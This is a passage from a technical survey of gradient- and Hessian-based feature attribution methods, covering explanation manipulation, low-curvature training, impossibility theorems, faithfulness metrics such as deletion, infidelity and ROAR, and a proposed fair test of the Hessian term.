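‖h(x + δ) − t‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation and g the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods, using a VGG-16 network. The classification never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001, yet the explanation of a dog photograph came to look like that of a cat. Integrated Gradients was among the six methods, so averaging gradients along a path didn't prevent the manipulation.

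The paper explains this geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way. For a SoftPlus network, the change in the gradient's direction is at most

|λmax| · D ≤ β · C · D

where D is the distance travelled along the surface, λmax is the surface's largest curvature nearby, β is the SoftPlus parameter and C depends on the weights. Along a direction u of length 1, the surface's curvature is uᵀHu/‖∇f‖, apart from its sign. A small gradient therefore makes an explanation easier to manipulate, just as a large Hessian does. The bound is an upper limit, so low curvature guarantees stability but high curvature doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed.

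Someone who controls a model's training can manipulate its explanations without changing the inputs. Realistic inputs occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that a function's derivatives perpendicular to this surface can take any values without affecting its outputs on the surface. Two models can therefore give the same outputs for all realistic inputs but have different saliency maps. Second derivatives can be changed in the same way, so a Hessian is no harder to falsify. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) altered the explanation maps of CLIP models towards chosen targets while preserving their predictions.

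### Training networks with less curvature

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measure curvature relative to the gradient:

C(x) = ‖H‖ / ‖∇f‖

where ‖H‖ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Multiplying a function by ten leaves C unchanged. For a short step of length r, the gradient changes by at most about r·C times its own length.

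Penalising the Hessian directly makes training slow, so they derived an upper bound on C from the properties of the individual layers and used it to design a cheaper penalty. Their networks use a version of SoftPlus shifted to pass through zero, which approaches the straight line z/2 as β falls to zero. Each activation layer learns its own β, and the penalty favours small values. The method also limits how much the linear layers can magnify their inputs. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR100, a collection of small images in 100 classes:

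| Training | Gradient size | C | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 500 |

When C is 271, a step of about 0.004 in the worst direction can change the gradient by as much as its own length. When C is 25, the same change takes a step about ten times as long. The gradients of the low-curvature networks were also about ten times as stable under random noise. The gradient penalty lowers curvature too, probably because the Gauss–Newton part of the loss Hessian consists largely of gradients. The "standard" network used SoftPlus with a β of 1,000 instead of ReLU, so the 271 partly reflects that choice.

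*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* found that a higher learning rate alone can have a similar effect. It measured how far a small, deliberately chosen change to an image could turn the explanation, on a scale from 0 to about 2. For a ResNet-50 trained on ten classes of photographs, raising the learning rate cut the average from 0.61 to 0.10 and increased accuracy from 77% to 83%. A gradient penalty achieved 0.11 but made training take about four times as long. For a vision transformer, the higher learning rate lowered the average only from 0.11 to 0.07. The higher rate also didn't reliably stabilise explanations based on attention weights, which depend on how evenly the attention is spread.

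The same experiments show why stability isn't enough. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation after training reduced the ResNet-50's score to 0.00, but its accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines max-sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation within a given radius of the input, and notes that an explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect score. If a network's behaviour changes over a short distance, a faithful local explanation has to change too.

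### Small steps and large steps

The logistic function turns the difference between two logits into a probability, and it shows how the Hessian's usefulness depends on distance. At z = 2, its value is 0.881, its slope is 0.105 and its second derivative is −0.080. The table compares the actual change in the function with the Taylor predictions:

| Step | Actual change | First order | Second order |
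|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.150 | −0.105 | −0.145 |
| −2 | −0.381 | −0.210 | −0.370 |
| −4 | −0.762 | −0.420 | −1.060 |
| −6 | −0.863 | −0.630 | −2.07 |

For steps down to about −4, the second-order prediction is closer than the first-order one. At −6, it predicts that a probability of 0.881 will fall by 2.07, which is impossible. As z decreases from 2, the function first gets steeper and then levels off as the probability approaches zero, but the Hessian at z = 2 captures only the initial steepening. The second-order term grows with the square of the step, so it is 36 times as large at −6 as at −1.

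Deletion tests move a feature all the way to its baseline. Ancona and colleagues show that this changes the output by the feature's value times the average slope along the way. In the example, the average slope over the step of −6 is 0.144. The Hessian at the input measures how fast the slope changes there, but it doesn't determine the average slope over the whole step.

For images, these steps can be very long. If every colour value of a CIFAR10 image is 0.5, setting a tenth of the 3,072 values to zero is a move of length 8.8, and blacking out the whole image is a move of length 27.7. SmoothHess's accurate local predictions were for moves of length 1 or less. Overshooting also happens in real networks. For example, Zhang and Wang's single-step correction more than doubled the error on one Pythia task. A large overshoot doesn't always spoil a deletion test, because the test uses only the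 order of the features. However, the quality of the local fit doesn't determine that order.

### Explanations as approximations over a neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe explanation as fitting a simple function g to the network f around an input. The explanation is the g that minimises the average error over a chosen set of random changes to the input. Eight popular methods fit this description with a linear g. They include LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on masked inputs, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values in a similar way. The methods differ in the changes they use and in whether g has to match the network's outputs or its slopes:

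| Method | Changes to the input | g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | outputs |
| Gradient times input | scaling by a factor just below 1 | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | scaling by a random factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Occlusion | masks involving one feature at a time | outputs |
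| LIME | random masks, weighted by closeness to the input | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | random masks, weighted by the Shapley rule | outputs |

Some second-order methods fit the same scheme if the explanation g can be quadratic. Matching slopes under Gaussian noise δ then means choosing a vector a and a matrix B to minimise the expected squared difference between a + Bδ and ∇f(x + δ). The best a is SmoothGrad, and the best B is given by the covariance formula of SmoothHess. SmoothHess is therefore the quadratic explanation whose slopes best match those of f in the Gaussian neighbourhood of x.

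Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation is best everywhere. Let m be the smallest worst-case error that any g of the chosen type can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation of that type fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least m. Allowing g to be quadratic can lower m, but m is zero only if the network is quadratic. Moreover, m is only a lower bound on that error, and the logistic example shows that a quadratic approximation can do much worse than a linear one outside its own neighbourhood.

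In their experiments, the faithfulness test favoured methods designed for the same kind of change that the test made to the features. They explained 100 predictions of a small neural network that estimated life expectancy from national statistics, then changed the features each method had ranked least important. The less the prediction changed, the better the method did. When they set the features to zero, occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

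### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attribution can be used to answer simple questions about a model near an input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

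Two functions of a single feature show the problem. One is f(x) = x. The other rises with a slope of 2 to a height of 3 at x = 1.5, then falls with a slope of −2. Both equal 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, so with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, every complete method gives the feature a score of 2. Yet increasing x from 2 raises the first function and lowers the second. Their gradients at the input, 1 and −2, distinguish them.

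The theorem extends this to any pair of behaviours near the input, as long as the model class is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions and the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. If a user tries to tell from the attribution which of two behaviours a model has, their worst-case success rates for the two behaviours can't add up to more than 1, which is what flipping a coin achieves. However, a user can always tell from the plain gradient whether a feature matters for sufficiently small changes.

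Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well each method could show whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it, mostly within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. These tasks suit local methods such as gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets. In the example, the score of 2 correctly measures how much the output changed from the baseline, but the user asked something else.

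The theorem covers Integrated Hessians when an analyst sums its rows to score single features, because *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* shows that these sums are the ordinary Integrated Gradients scores. The full matrix can't distinguish the two functions above either, because each has only one feature and the matrix's single entry is 2 for both. The theorem doesn't cover the Taylor scores, CASO, HETA or the set scores of *H-Sets*, because these don't generally add up to the change in output. They may still be unreliable, but scores that include the slope at the input could distinguish the two functions.

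*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that common explanations reveal nothing new about a model unless one assumes that it is simple or robust. A limit on curvature is one such assumption. For example, if a function's slope is 1 at the input and its second derivative never exceeds 0.5 in size, the slope can't reach zero less than two units from the input. The Hessian at the input doesn't guarantee this, since the curvature may be larger elsewhere. Low-curvature training can make the assumption more plausible.

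Correlated features cause separate difficulties. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups can succeed. This supports explaining interactions separately, whether one finds them with a Hessian or by masking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on equally good models that use the features differently. A Hessian can't resolve this conflict because it describes only one of those models.

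Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and testing the model directly. For a model with ten features whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. The test gives no false alarms and detects more than 90% of such effects.

### What deletion, insertion and infidelity reward

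A deletion test gives a high score to a ranking that matches the effects of the kind of removal it uses. Huang and Chan note that if the test tracks the predicted probability, a method that measures the effect of zeroing each feature should in theory get the best possible score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) chooses the ranking to optimise the insertion and deletion curves directly. A high score for such a method shows that the optimisation worked, but is not independent evidence of faithfulness.

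The score also depends on the baseline, the values that replace removed features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that changing the baseline can change which attribution method ranks best. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reports that when random values replaced the removed features, SHAP's average insertion score was worse than a random ranking's. A poor score can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the network reacts unpredictably to artificial inputs.

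Infidelity, the other measure that Yeh and colleagues define, tests the values of the scores as well as their order:

infidelity = E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the explanation and I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. The measure is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in output. Yeh and colleagues prove that the distribution of I determines which explanation scores best. The gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature, occlusion for removing one feature, and Shapley values for removing suitably weighted groups of features.

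The next table gives the infidelity of several explanations of x1·x2 at (2, 3), with each explanation written as the contributions of x1 and x2. In the last column, removing only x1, only x2, or both is equally likely.

| Explanation | Removing one feature | Removing one or both |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input: 6, 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients: 3, 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6, 6, and −6 for the pair | 0 | 0 |

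Gradient times input does better than Integrated Gradients in the first test and worse in the second. With one score per feature, scores of 4 and 4 give the lowest error in the second test, although no standard method produces them. The pair score, which comes from the Hessian, eliminates the error. Infidelity can therefore favor explanations that account for curvature, if the test removes features together and allows scores for pairs.

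### Retraining, synthetic data and randomised weights

Remove and retrain (ROAR), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), avoids testing a network on inputs unlike its training data. It removes the highest-ranked features from every image, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. In a CIFAR10 test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients didn't lower accuracy until 70% of them were gone. Removing them in the order ranked by Grad-CAM lowered accuracy more.

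ROAR favors explanations that identify information no other feature can replace. If two features are copies of each other, removing one may have no effect, even if the original network used only that one. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, whereas AOPC measures the model being explained. The retrained networks have different Hessians, so ROAR is a poor test of whether using the original network's curvature improved the explanation.

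With synthetic data, researchers know the formula that generated the data and can check explanations against it. The simulations used to test Integrated Hessians, for example, scored methods by how well they ranked the interactions in that formula. This works only if the network has learned the formula, and the network's accuracy is evidence of that but not proof. A Hessian that correctly describes the network at the input can also score poorly on such tests, as in the exclusive-or example.

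Parameter-randomisation tests check whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces trained weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or cumulatively through the network, and compares the explanations before and after. An explanation that hardly changes can't be describing the learned function. Passing is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because almost any calculation that uses the weights will change when they do. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the task. Plain gradients passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and so did guided backpropagation, which had done badly in the original checks.

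*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested both of Yeh and colleagues' measures on networks with randomised weights. Infidelity rose sharply after two or three layers were randomised, but max-sensitivity barely changed. A stability score such as max-sensitivity may therefore be almost the same for a trained network and a partly random one.

### Testing the Hessian term by itself

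A fair test of curvature compares the same method with and without the Hessian term, at equal compute:

1. Choose the output, the baseline and a set of removals, with single features, pairs and larger groups.
2. For each displacement δ, predict the change in output as ∇fᵀδ and as ∇fᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ. Run the network to find the actual change.
3. Time the Hessian calculation, and let the first-order version spend the same time on gradients at other points.
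4. Tune both versions equally. Compare their values and their rankings, with separate results for short and long steps and for confident and uncertain predictions.

A Hessian–vector product takes at least as long as computing about two gradients, and two gradients can predict the change more accurately. In the logistic example, gradients evaluated a quarter and three quarters of the way along a step of −6 predict a change of −0.915. The error is 0.05, compared with 1.21 for the second-order prediction. For the step of −1, two gradients predict −0.1496, which is closer to the actual −0.1497 than the second-order prediction of −0.145. But gradients along one path don't show which features interact, so pair scores need their own test, such as a comparison with the second difference from four runs of the network.

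Few published experiments meet this standard. HETA's ablation removed the Hessian term but didn't use the saved time for the remaining terms. SmoothHess comes closer because it can be compared with SmoothGrad using the same gradients, but that comparison covers only short steps. Nobody has yet tested the CASO conjecture about uncertain predictions this way.

Zhang and Wang's study of activation patching comes closest to a fair test, though it scores internal parts of a model rather than input features. It measures compute in backward passes and counts each corrected step as two. In the PyTorch timings given earlier, however, a Hessian–vector product for a transformer took as long as four or five gradients, so a comparison by running time could favour Integrated Gradients more.

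Zhang and Wang report that on the difficult Pythia task, their five-step correction beat Integrated Gradients with 35 steps while using less than a third of the compute. The fairer comparison is with ten-step Integrated Gradients, which used the same compute as the correction and had slightly lower error.

They also tried a correction that needs less compute because it uses only the second derivative of each neuron's own activation function. Its error exceeded 750%, which was worse than making no correction. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's and almost unrelated to it, so a fair test has to use the full Hessian–vector product.

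The curvature correction improved the estimated effects more clearly than their overall ranking. Across all attention heads, the rank correlation with the true effects stayed the same or rose slightly, but the correction helped identify the most important heads. On one GPT-2 task, the five-step version raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70% to 83%. A test that uses only the overall ranking could miss much of this improvement.
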